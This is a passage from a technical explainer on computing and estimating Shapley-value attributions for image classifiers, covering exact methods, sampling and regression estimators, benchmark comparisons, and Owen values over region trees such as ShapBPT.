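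Results on tabular data were less dramatic. VeriSHAP found exact values for games with up to 2^25 coalitions, whereas the enumeration routine in the shap library ran out of memory beyond 2^20. For one data set with 60 features, VeriSHAP narrowed every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but could not reach 1% within ten minutes. For three data sets with fewer features, it found no tight limits. The type of network also affected the running time. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are otherwise linear, took 25 seconds, while a similar one with the curved tanh function took 670 seconds.

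### Models without interactions

VeriSHAP finishes in a single step if the model is linear, and in that case a formula does the job as well. Let the score be

f(x) = a + w(1) × x(1) + … + w(d) × x(d),

and let b be the baseline image. Pixel i contributes w(i) × x(i) to the score when it is visible and w(i) × b(i) when it is hidden. Revealing it therefore changes the score by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w(i) × (x(i) − b(i)).

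The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so the average over coalitions is that same number:

φ(i) = w(i) × (x(i) − b(i)).

In a linear model, a pixel with weight 2, brightness 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5 has a Shapley value of 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. A colour pixel gets the sum of these products over its three channels. Occlusion also gives these values for a linear model, and Ancona and colleagues prove that several gradient-based methods do too when the baseline is zero.

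The score can also be nonlinear in each pixel, as long as the pixels don't interact. In a generalised additive model, the score is a sum of functions g(i), each of one input, and the Shapley value of input i is g(i) at the actual value minus g(i) at the baseline. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, point out that such a model yields its Shapley values along with its prediction, but is too limited for images. A sum of single-pixel functions cannot express that a bright pixel forms an edge only if the pixel beside it is dark.

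Shapley values are also easy to compute exactly for some functions with interactions. Max pooling outputs the largest of its inputs. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 4 and the baseline is 0, all three inputs share the first unit of output equally, the inputs of 3 and 4 share the next two units equally, and the input of 4 gets the last unit. The Shapley values are therefore 1/3, 4/3 and 7/3.

### Harsanyi interactions

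In all these cases, the interactions are either absent or simple enough to work out by hand. The economist John Harsanyi introduced a general way to measure them in 1963. The Harsanyi interaction I(S) is the part of a coalition's value that the smaller groups inside it don't account for:

I(S) = v(S) − v(no players) − Σ I(L), summed over every smaller non-empty set L inside S.

The calculation starts with single players, then moves to larger sets. In the three-pixel example, revealing pixel 1 alone changes nothing, so I(1) = 0. Revealing pixel 2 alone lowers the logit by 1, so I(2) = −1. Revealing both raises it by 1, so I(1, 2) = 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2. The same steps give I(3) = −1, I(2, 3) = 1 and zero for the other two sets. The four nonzero values are the weights of the terms that made up this game in the uniqueness proof.

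The equal split in that proof followed from the axioms, but it also follows directly from the orders of arrival. An interaction among k players takes effect at the moment the last of them appears. In a random order, each of the k is equally likely to be last, so each receives the whole interaction in one order out of k. On average that comes to I(S)/k. Adding up the shares gives

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i.

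A game with d players has 2^d − 1 interactions, so calculating them all takes as many evaluations as enumeration. The formula saves work only if most interactions are zero and we know in advance which ones are nonzero.

### A network of AND gates

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network with this information built in. An ordinary convolution, max-pooling and ReLU first produce a 14×14 or 16×16 grid of locations, each with a list of feature values. These locations are the players, and hiding one means setting all its features to zero.

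A unit in the next block takes its input from a few nearby locations, called its children, which are chosen during training. The unit computes a weighted sum of their features, sets the sum to zero if any child is zero, and then applies ReLU. Setting the sum to zero in this way makes the unit an AND gate. Units in later blocks work the same way, but their children are units in the previous block. A unit's receptive field is the set of locations that feed into it, directly or through its children.

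If one location is hidden, every unit that has it as a child outputs zero. So does every unit that has one of those units as a child, and so on through the blocks. Units whose receptive fields don't include the location keep the same output. On masked versions of an image, unit u therefore outputs its full-image value z(u) if its whole receptive field R(u) is visible, and 0 otherwise. Its output, as a function of which locations are visible, is a game with a single Harsanyi interaction, of size z(u).

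The score for a class is a weighted sum of all the units in all the blocks. By linearity, the location's Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ w(u) × z(u) / |R(u)|, summed over every unit u that has i in its receptive field.

One run of the network gives every z(u). The weights and receptive fields are already known, so no further runs are needed to compute the map. The three-pixel logit would need four units, with receptive fields {2}, {3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. If each outputs 1 on the full image and their weights are −1, −1, 2 and 1, a single run gives attributions of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for pixels 1, 2 and 3, without any masked images.

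Wang and colleagues had earlier computed exact values with a different design, the Shallow ShapNet. It consists of many small networks, or modules, that each see at most k inputs, usually two to four. Each module computes its own Shapley values by enumerating up to 2^k coalitions, and linearity allows these values to be added across modules. With k = 4, the network cannot capture a pattern that depends on five patches together, and covering every set of four patches in a 14×14 grid would take about 60 million modules. A Deep ShapNet stacks such layers to capture larger patterns. Its attributions still add up to the output, but they are no longer exact Shapley values.

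Chen, Lou and colleagues compared all three networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They could not enumerate all the locations, so they measured the attribution error on 12 locations at a time and held the rest fixed.

| Network | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attribution error, MNIST | Attribution error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
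| HarsanyiNet | 99.2% | 89.3% | 0.0000001 | 0.00000007 |
| Shallow ShapNet | 40.2% | 20.5% | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 |
| Deep ShapNet | 93.9% | 73.5% | 0.89 | 0.41 |

The tiny errors are rounding errors. The ShapNet figures come from the competing team, which ran the published code ten times on each image data set and kept the best result. But the Shallow ShapNet's score on CIFAR-10 is so close to the 10% expected from guessing that better tuning would hardly make the model accurate.

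HarsanyiNet's values for all locations at once could be checked only against sampling, which estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen coalitions. On MNIST, the two sets of values differed by 0.017 after 5,000 rounds of sampling and by 0.012 after 10,000. The gap shrank by a factor of about 1.4, as random error should when the number of samples doubles, which suggests that nearly all of it came from the sampling. Sampling took about 20,000 rounds to converge to the maps HarsanyiNet produced in one run.

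### The price of a special network

HarsanyiNet gives exact attributions only for its own predictions. Training one does not explain why an existing network called a photograph a dog, because two networks can agree on nearly every label and still rely on different parts of the image. The method suits people who are choosing a network for a new task and are willing to design it around the need for explanations.

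HarsanyiNet took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network of the same size. The loss of accuracy can be small. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, HarsanyiNet reached 95.5%, against 97.9% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On chest X-rays it did slightly better than a network designed for them, with 96.8% against 96.3%. For these tests, however, it worked on features from a network already trained on photographs. Each of the 14×14 feature locations depends on a wide area of the image that overlaps with its neighbours' areas. The Shapley values are exact for a game between these locations, but hiding a location is not the same as covering a patch of the image.

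The design also fixes the baseline at zero, so nobody can recompute the map with a second baseline to see how much it changes. AND gates are poorly suited to redundancy. If either of a dog's ears is enough to raise the score by 1, the interactions are +1 for each ear and −1 for the pair. If any one of ten patches is enough, there are 1,023 nonzero interactions, one for every nonempty group of patches, and the network needs a unit for each.

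Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because ordinary networks use few strong interactions. In one test, they computed all 256 interactions among eight regions of a digit image and found that most were close to zero. Eight regions is a small test, though, and a network with few strong interactions can still have some that involve many players. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, tested an estimator that ignores all interactions among five or more players. It worked well on most models made of decision trees but did much worse on an image network and a language network, where the ignored interactions were strong. This result counts against ShapNet's cap of four inputs but not against HarsanyiNet, which doesn't limit the size of an interaction.

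### What small exact games are good for

Exact values for an existing image classifier are therefore usually available only when the players are a few large regions. In *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for the Shapley-value package shapiq, the players are the nine patches of a 3×3 grid, so 512 evaluations are enough. Such a map is coarse, since a single patch can contain an ear, part of a fence and some sky. With about 20 well-chosen segments, though, an exact map takes 17 minutes and may be all a user needs. The stored table of evaluations also gives every Harsanyi interaction and the full range of each player's marginal contributions, which its Shapley value averages.

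Small games are mainly used to test estimators. Fumagalli and colleagues computed exact values for 30 photographs, using a vision transformer and a 4×4 grid, and measured each estimator's error against them. The exact values took about 2 million evaluations in all. They can also expose programming mistakes that would be hard to notice in a plausible-looking map, such as a wrong coalition weight or a mask applied to the wrong patch.

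Exact values can be computed for much larger games when the model is a decision tree, and one test by Fumagalli and colleagues had 101 players. But an estimator's results on trees may not carry over to neural networks, as the trouble with larger interactions shows. When Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values as the reference, TreeMSR, an estimator already tested on large tree models, did well on neural networks for some data sets and poorly for others. A test game should therefore use the network that the estimator will later explain, with the same baseline and output, and reduce only the number of players. Even then, an estimator that does well with 16 patches may not do well with 196, since each patch is smaller and more of its effect may depend on its neighbours.

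## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

An image with 196 patches has about 10^59 masked versions, too many to evaluate, so the map has to be an estimate. A Shapley value is an average over orders, so the simplest way to estimate it is to sample orders at random.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the fully masked image and on the full image.
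2. Shuffle the players into a random order.
3. Starting from the fully masked image, reveal the players one at a time in that order. Run the network after each step and record the change in output as the marginal contribution of the player just revealed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orders, then average each player's recorded changes.

In *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, Jansma (2026) traces the method to a 1960 paper by Mann and Shapley and uses it to divide the warming in a climate model among greenhouse gases and other causes. The estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, even after a single sampled order, and a null player gets exactly zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier version samples separate orders for each feature, which takes about twice as many evaluations and loses exact efficiency. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe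 a simple way to restore it by splitting the missing amount equally among the players.

Every order includes the fully masked image and the full image, which need evaluating only once, so M orders of d players take at most 2 + M × (d − 1) evaluations. For 196 patches, 100 orders take at most 19,502 evaluations, or about 20 seconds at 1,000 evaluations per second. For 50,176 pixels, a single order takes 50,177 evaluations, and 100 orders take about 5 million.

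The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. Here it is s / √M, where s is the standard deviation of the player's recorded changes. If a patch's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100 orders give a standard error of 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. If revealing the whole image raises the logit by 10, the average attribution across 196 patches is 0.051, about the same size as the standard error. The 95% confidence interval for a patch with this average estimate runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so its attribution could be positive or negative. Reducing the standard error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders, or about 1.95 million evaluations.

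Estimates for single pixels are worse. In the earlier example, an ear of 400 pixels raises the dog logit by 4 as soon as 100 of them are visible. In each order, one ear pixel gets the whole 4 and the other 399 get nothing. After 100 orders, more than three quarters of the ear's pixels still have an attribution of zero and most of the rest have 0.04, although the true value is 0.01 for all of them. The map looks like scattered dots. The total for the ear is nevertheless exactly 4 after a single order, because the errors of the separate pixels cancel. When estimating the attribution of a whole region, it is therefore better to add up its players' changes within each order and calculate the standard error of that total.

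A simple way to improve the estimate is to follow each sampled order with its reverse. In the three-pixel example, the order 2, 1, 3 gives changes of 2, −1 and 0 for pixels 1, 2 and 3, and the reverse order, 3, 1, 2, gives 0, 2 and −1. The averages are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. Averaging any other order with its reverse gives the same result, because reversing an order swaps which of two pixels comes last, so each gets half of their interaction.

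Averaging over an order and its reverse does not give exact Shapley values for an interaction among three players. The first and last of the three get half each and the middle one gets nothing, when each should get a third. Jansma shows that pairing each order with its reverse reduces the variance of a player's estimate only if the changes in value when that player is added are negatively correlated between the two orders. If they are positively correlated, the estimate is worse than one from the same number of independent orders.

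### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each evaluation helps to estimate at most two players' values, those of the player just revealed and the player who comes next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every evaluation for all players at once. It approximates the game with an additive function, in which each visible player adds a fixed amount:

g(S) = v(no players) + Σ β(i), summed over every player i in S.

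The amounts β(i) are chosen to minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(S) × ( v(S) − g(S) )², summed over every coalition S except the empty and full ones,

with weights

w(S) = 1 / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ),

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. There is one constraint, which is that the β(i) must add up to v(all players) − v(no players).

If the sum runs over all coalitions, the β(i) that minimize the error are exactly the Shapley values. This is because, at the minimum, raising β(i) slightly and lowering another player's β(k) by the same amount must leave the error unchanged to first order. This changes g(S) only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players. The weighted misses, w(S) × (v(S) − g(S)), must therefore have the same total over coalitions with i but not k as over coalitions with k but not i.

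Each coalition with i but not k consists of i and a set T of other players, and it has a counterpart made of k and the same T. The additive function differs by β(i) − β(k) between the two. The weights w(T ∪ {i}), added up over every possible T, come to 1/d. Solving for the difference gives

β(i) − β(k) = Σ d × w(T ∪ {i}) × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {k}) ), summed over every set T without i and k.

The factor d × w(T ∪ {i}) equals |T|! × (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. Subtracting player k's Shapley value from player i's, both written in the subset form, gives the same sum with the same factor. So any two coefficients differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. Since the coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, they are equal.

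This holds even when the additive function fits poorly. In the three-pixel example, all six coalitions have a weight of 1/6, and the best fit doesn't match the value of any of them.

| Visible pixels | v | Additive fit g | Miss, v − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2, 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

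In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of coalitions. If it draws coalition S with probability p(S), it gives that term the weight w(S) / p(S), which corrects for drawing some coalitions more often than others. The estimator is consistent, because as the sample grows, the sampled problem approaches the full one and its solution approaches the Shapley values. Small samples can introduce some bias, though Chen and colleagues report that it is negligible in tests with a moderate number of samples.

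The original version draws coalitions in proportion to w(S). With 196 patches, it is about 49 times as likely to pick a coalition of size 1 as one of size 98. Coalitions of extreme size show the effect of a single patch most directly, but sampling them so often leaves few evaluations for the sizes in between.

Convergence can be very slow for images. Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a vision transformer with 196 patches and found that it needed more than 100,000 evaluations per image. They also compared it with a network trained to predict the Shapley values directly, whose predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values. The original KernelSHAP took about 120,000 evaluations to reach the same correlation. A version that evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs took about 40,000, but it needed between 300,000 and 1.2 million to converge fully, which took 30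 minutes to two hours per image.

With too few evaluations, two runs on the same input can disagree. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one row of a data set about dry beans, with 200 evaluations per run, and kept four features each time. The selections had an overlap of 0.74, where 1 means that all runs agree. They propose evaluating every coalition with one player visible or one hidden, then every coalition with two visible or two hidden, and so on. If the available evaluations exactly complete one of these layers, every run gives the same result because no coalitions are chosen at random.

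But a repeatable map can still be wrong. Suppose a logit rises by 4 as soon as two of an ear's four patches are visible. In the 392 images with only one patch visible or only one hidden, the logit is low whichever patch is visible and high whichever patch is hidden. A fit to these images alone therefore gives all 196 patches the same attribution, about 0.02. The Shapley values are 1 for each ear patch and 0 for every other patch.

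### Pairing each coalition with its complement

In the paired sampling that sped up KernelSHAP, whenever the sample includes a coalition S, it also includes the complementary coalition of all players outside S. If one masked image shows only the dog's head, the next shows everything except the head. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

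For years, researchers used pairing without a general explanation of its success. The OddSHAP paper by Fumagalli and colleagues provides one by splitting the value function into two parts. If S′ is the complement of S, the parts are

v_odd(S) = ( v(S) − v(S′) ) / 2

v_even(S) = ( v(S) + v(S′) ) / 2

The even and odd parts of v add up to v, so by linearity a player's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the two parts. Its value for the even part is always zero. Suppose the even part rises by 3 when player i joins coalition S. Let T be the set of all players other than i who are not in S. Then T is the complement of S ∪ {i}, and T ∪ {i} is the complement of S. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, so it falls by 3 when i joins T. S and T have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the two changes cancel.

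The Shapley values therefore depend only on the odd part, so information about the even part does not help estimate them. If the samples are unpaired, the even part can also distort the estimates. Suppose we evaluate the three-pixel example only on the empty image, the full image, pixel 1 alone and pixel 2 alone. The additive function can match the outputs exactly with attributions of 0 for pixel 1 and −1 for pixel 2, and efficiency then requires an attribution of 2 for pixel 3. The true Shapley values are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, respectively.

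Now suppose we evaluate pixel 1 alone and its complement, pixels 2 and 3. The best compromise misses both outputs by −1 and gives pixel 1 its exact value of 1. If we add a second pair, pixel 2 alone and pixels 1 and 3, pixel 2 gets its exact value of 0.5 and pixel 3 gets the remaining −0.5. In the table of misses above, each coalition has the same miss as its complement, so all the error is in the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing always separates the regression into one fit for the odd part and another for the even part.

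The three-pixel result is exact because the game has no interactions among more than two pixels, which makes the odd part additive. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP is exact for all such games, given enough pairs to determine the fit. With larger interactions, pairing still removes the even part, but the odd part is no longer additive and some sampling error remains. But the second image of each pair is not an independent sample, so pairing gives the regression only half as many separate observations of the odd part. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing could therefore do worse in principle, although it did better on every data set they tested with 10,000 evaluations.

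### Four newer estimators

Musco and Witter's LeverageSHAP fits the same additive function as KernelSHAP and is also consistent, but it samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. In regression, a leverage score measures how much one observation can influence the fit. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition's leverage score is 1 / C(d, |S|), so the algorithm can pick a size from 1 to d − 1 uniformly at random and then pick a random coalition of that size. It also uses complementary pairs.

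LeverageSHAP provably reaches a given accuracy with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of players d, roughly as d × log d. The error bound is weaker when an additive function fits the game poorly, so it is least useful when interactions are strong. On eight data sets with tree models, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the shap library, which also uses pairing.

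In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit a more flexible function than an additive one by including a term for each chosen group of players, which counts only when the whole group is visible. After fitting the coefficients, they divide each one equally among the group's members, as with Harsanyi interactions. They prove that the method is consistent for any choice of groups. The additive fit is a projection of the game onto the space of additive functions, and projecting onto a larger space first gives the same result.

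With 196 patches, the regression has 19,110 terms for pairs and about 1.2 million for groups of three, and it needs at least as many evaluations as terms. If the sample uses complements, adding only pairs does not improve the estimates, because paired KernelSHAP already gives exactly the same ones. Improvement then starts with groups of three, which are practical only in small games or if most of them are left out.

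RegressionMSR comes from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the network's output from the list of visible players. The exact Shapley values of such an ensemble are quick to compute, but trees fitted to a sample rarely match the network everywhere. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, explain how a correction makes the method consistent. By linearity,

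φ(i) for the network = φ(i) for the trees + φ(i) for the difference between network and trees.

RegressionMSR computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by maximum sample reuse (MSR). MSR uses the form of the Shapley value that adds the values of coalitions with player i and subtracts the values of those without it, so every evaluation contributes to every player's estimate. On its own, MSR is noisy because its variance grows with the square of the values it averages. If the outputs are around 10 and the trees' errors are around 0.5, applying MSR to the errors instead of the outputs makes the noise roughly 20 times smaller.

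OddSHAP also begins with decision trees, but uses them only to decide which interactions to include. Its building block for a group of players equals +1 when an even number of them are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Swapping visible and hidden players flips this sign only if the group has an odd number of members, so only those groups belong to the odd part, and OddSHAP ignores the rest. It picks the odd-sized groups that matter most in the tree model, then fits them and the single players jointly by weighted least squares.

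By default, OddSHAP includes one term for every ten evaluations. With 1,705 evaluations and 16 players, that allows 16 single-player terms and 155 terms for larger groups. The estimator is consistent because its regression, whichever groups it includes, gives the exact Shapley values once it has all the coalitions. But if there are fewer than ten evaluations per player, OddSHAP returns the tree model's values without correction.

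According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main part of the error in all these regression and tree-based estimators depends on how they sample coalitions and which simpler function they substitute for the network. KernelSHAP uses an additive function. The paper's estimator, EASE, uses part of its evaluation budget to learn a good function and sampling rule, then draws new coalitions for the final estimate. In the paper's tests, EASE had lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

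### The OddSHAP benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) benchmarked eleven estimators on eight games with known Shapley values, using 30 predictions for each game and about 100 evaluations per player. The table gives the mean squared error, in millionths, for three of the games.

| Estimator | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Language model, 14 tokens | Tree model, 30 features | Average rank, all games |
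|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 120 | 620 | 110 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 35 | 77 | 32 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, groups up to three | 38 | 80 | 40 | 3.25 |
| Decision trees without correction | 46 | 360 | 420 | 5.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 10 | 31 | 300 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 46 | 4.2 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both neural networks. On the vision transformer, with 1,705 evaluations per photograph, the typical error in the network's output was about 0.0036 for OddSHAP and 0.0032 for RegressionMSR, a difference too small to matter much when choosing between them. Both were clearly more accurate than permutation sampling, whose squared error was 12 times that of RegressionMSR. Permutation sampling would need about 20,000 evaluations to match RegressionMSR's accuracy, nearly a third of the 65,536 that give exact values.

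The uncorrected trees had more than four times the squared error of RegressionMSR on the vision transformer. PolySHAP did no better than LeverageSHAP on the neural networks, probably because fitting 696 coefficients to 1,705 evaluations left too much noise in each coefficient. But on a tree model that predicts house prices, the groups of three reduced the squared error about a thousandfold.

The other six games all used tree models, including the largest, which had 101 features. On that game, OddSHAP's error was about a quarter of RegressionMSR's. The benchmark has no image game with more than 16 patches, so it is uncertain which estimator is best for a photograph divided into 196 patches.

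### Choosing an estimator and a budget

With up to about 16 players, enumeration takes around a minute, so estimation is unnecessary. For a few dozen segments and a budget of about 100 evaluations per player, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP performed best in the benchmark. LeverageSHAP with pairing is simpler and a sound choice for smaller budgets. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups for large budgets.

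Permutation sampling is less accurate for the same number of evaluations, but it is easy to program and gives a standard error for every player. Like LeverageSHAP, it also keeps component maps additive if all components use the same masked images. When many players have almost no effect, it can help to use more evaluations on those whose marginal contributions vary most. Chen and colleagues found that this adaptive sampling converged fastest on a data set with 280 features, while paired KernelSHAP was fastest on those with 10 and 79. Adaptive sampling might also help with a photograph that has a large plain background.

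The number of orders to sample depends on the smallest difference that would change how someone reads the map, which determines the target standard error. A pilot run of 20 orders, about 3,900 evaluations for 196 patches, gives a rough standard deviation s for each patch. The number of orders needed is (s / target standard error)². With s = 0.5 and a target of 0.02, this is 625 orders, or about 122,000 evaluations, which take two minutes at 1,000 per second. If each order is followed by its reverse, s should be the standard deviation of the pair averages, because the two orders in a pair are not independent.

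Jansma also gives a guarantee that needs no pilot run. If no player's marginal contributions span a range of more than r, all d estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ after

M = r² / (2ε²) × ln(2d / δ)

orders. For 196 patches, a range of 4, an error of at most 0.05 and a probability of 95%, that comes to about 28,700 orders and 5.6 million evaluations. The formula has to cover the worst possible spread of contributions, so it usually demands far more than necessary.

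Permutation sampling can average over reference photographs by using a new random reference for each order, instead of evaluating every coalition with 50 references. The average is still correct, and its standard error includes the variation between references. One hundred orders of 196 patches take 19,601 evaluations this way, only 99 more than with a fixed baseline.

The regression estimators have no equally simple formula for the standard error. One can instead run the estimator ten times with independently sampled coalitions, average the ten maps, and divide the standard deviation across the maps by √10 to estimate the standard error of the average. Each run needs several times as many evaluations as there are players, or the fit will be unstable. This method detects random error but not bias. It is therefore unsuitable for decision trees used without a correction, because they could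 give the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

It's best to choose the stopping rule before looking at the map, because a map can look plausible long before it is accurate. A reasonable rule is to stop when the largest standard error is below a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. Even then, about ten of the 196 patches will have a true value outside their 95% interval, so a single bright patch in the background may be noise. If the budget runs out first, merging patches into larger regions leaves fewer values to estimate but makes the map coarser.

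## Cheaper maps from region trees and trained explainers

Merging patches into regions saves evaluations, and the regions can differ in size. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a useful map might have small regions around the dog's head and only one or two for the grass. A region tree produces such a map by starting with the whole image and repeatedly splitting the regions that matter most to the score, but it leaves out many of the coalitions that the Shapley value averages over. Another way to save evaluations is to train a second network, called an explainer, that takes an image and outputs its whole map at once, though with no guarantee about the error on a particular image.

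### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages a player's marginal contributions only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. So while one group is arriving, every other group is either fully visible or fully hidden.

Suppose pixels 1 and 2 of the three-pixel example form one group and pixel 3 is on its own. This rules out the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, in which pixel 3 is added between the other two. In the remaining four orders, pixel 1 contributes 0, 2, 0 and 2, pixel 2 contributes 1, −1, 2 and 0, and pixel 3 contributes 0, 0, −1 and −1. The averages are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values.

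They agree because the example has no interactions among more than two pixels. Reversing an order keeps the groups together, so each pixel in a pair still comes last half the time and gets half of the pair's interaction. Interactions among three or more pixels can change the result. If a score rises by 1 only when three pixels are all visible, the Shapley value gives each pixel 1/3. With pixels 1 and 2 in a group, the Owen value gives 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to pixel 3. If pixels 2 and 3 are grouped instead, pixel 1 gets 1/2.

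The three pixels play identical roles in that game, so the Owen value breaks the symmetry axiom for pixels in different groups. Two groupings can therefore produce different Owen maps of the same network and image, even without sampling error.

In return, there are fewer coalitions to evaluate. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of six players in groups of two, three and one. A player in the group of two has eight marginal contributions to average instead of 32.

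### Working down a binary tree

Groups can contain smaller groups. Rashid and colleagues write the Owen value for a tree in which every region splits into two until it reaches single pixels. Let T be a region that contains pixel i, and let Q be the set of pixels already visible outside T. If T splits into T1 and T2, with pixel i in T1, then

Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ × Ω(i; Q, T1) + ½ × Ω(i; Q ∪ T2, T1).

So T2 is hidden in one term and fully visible in the other. If T has no further splits, its pixels share its marginal contribution equally:

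Ω(i; Q, T) = ( v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ) / |T|.

The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty.

Splitting T for a given Q takes two evaluations, v(Q ∪ T1) and v(Q ∪ T2), because v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T) are already known. It leaves four smaller problems, since each half needs explaining with the other half hidden and with it visible. If a(d) is the number of evaluations for a balanced tree of depth d, then a(d) = 4 × a(d − 1) + 2, starting from a(0) = 0. The solution is

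a(d) = 2 × (4^d − 1) / 3,

so the cost grows as O(4^d), or fourfold with each level. The table adds the two evaluations of the empty and full images.

| Depth | Regions | Evaluations for Owen values | Evaluations for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | 2,732 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 8 | 256 | 43,692 | about 10^77 |

Each level also doubles the number of regions, so the number of evaluations is only about two thirds of the square of the number of regions. The tree needs fewer evaluations because it never uses some coalitions. With four regions, it omits the four coalitions that show exactly one region from each half of the image. If a network recognises a dog from its head in one half and its paws in the other, no evaluation will show just the head and the paws.

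Computing Owen values with a balanced tree over 196 patches takes about 28,000 network evaluations, or half a minute at 1,000 per second, and the values have no random error. A balanced tree over all 50,176 pixels takes about 1.9 billion evaluations, or three weeks at the same rate.

To get attributions for single pixels, the usual method is to split regions adaptively within a fixed budget. At each step, the algorithm splits the region with the largest total attribution. The pseudocode in *ShapBPT* instead takes pieces in order of their weight in the average, and so goes down the tree level by level. When the budget runs out, the pixels of each unsplit region share its attribution equally. The attributions always add up to v(all players) minus v(no players), because a split only divides a region's total between its halves. In the three-pixel example, if the budget runs out before pixels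 1 and 2 are separated, their total of 1.5 is correct, but they get 0.75 each instead of 1 and 0.5.

Choosing regions by their totals can miss important regions whose effects cancel out. If one half of a region raises the logit by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the total is zero, so the algorithm may never split the region. Deep splits also take many evaluations. A limit of 1,000 evaluations is enough for five complete levels, which take 684, but splitting just one region at depth 8 for every possible Q takes 512. If each component has its own splits, the component maps may no longer add up to the map for the class.

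### Rectangles or shapes

Because deep splits take so many evaluations, a good tree isolates the important parts of an image within the first few levels. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software package uses rectangles. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, then repeats this on each half, down to single pixels if the evaluation limit allows. Every image of the same size gets the same tree, so the first two levels cut a dog in the middle of the picture into pieces. h-Shap, which also uses rectangles, needs fewer evaluations but only handles games whose values are 0 or 1, so Rashid and colleagues left it out of their tests.

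ShapBPT builds its tree from the image instead. It uses the Binary Partition Tree algorithm, which engineers developed to represent images at several scales for MPEG-7, a standard for describing multimedia content. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, defined as

distance = (sum of squared colour ranges) × area × √perimeter.

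The colour range, area and perimeter are all those of the region that the merger would create. The colour range is the difference between the highest and lowest value in a colour channel. If this range is five times as large for one merger as for another in every channel, the distance is 25 times as large, other things being equal. The area term keeps the tree balanced by delaying mergers between large regions, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes. Once all the pixels have merged into one region, reversing the mergers gives the splits.

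In the earlier example of the 400-pixel ear, 100 orders of permutation sampling gave only scattered dots. But if the ear is a single region three levels down the tree, 44 evaluations are enough to find its contribution of 4 to the dog logit. Dividing this equally among the 400 pixels gives each one 0.01, its exact Shapley value. A rectangle that contains part of the ear and some background would spread the credit over both.

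But colour is only a rough guide to what belongs together. A brown dog on a brown carpet may merge with the carpet, and a black and white dog may end up in several branches. Unlike methods that fix the segments in advance, region trees can correct such mistakes with further splits, but each correction uses some of the compute budget.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on 574 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a grey baseline and budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. They measured how the output changed as pixels appeared or disappeared in order of attribution, and how well the highest-ranked pixels matched a human-drawn outline of the object. ShapBPT was at or near the top on every measure. The rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT as pixels appeared and worse as they disappeared. Only GradCAM, which makes a heat map from the gradients at a late layer, matched the outlines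 about as well as ShapBPT.

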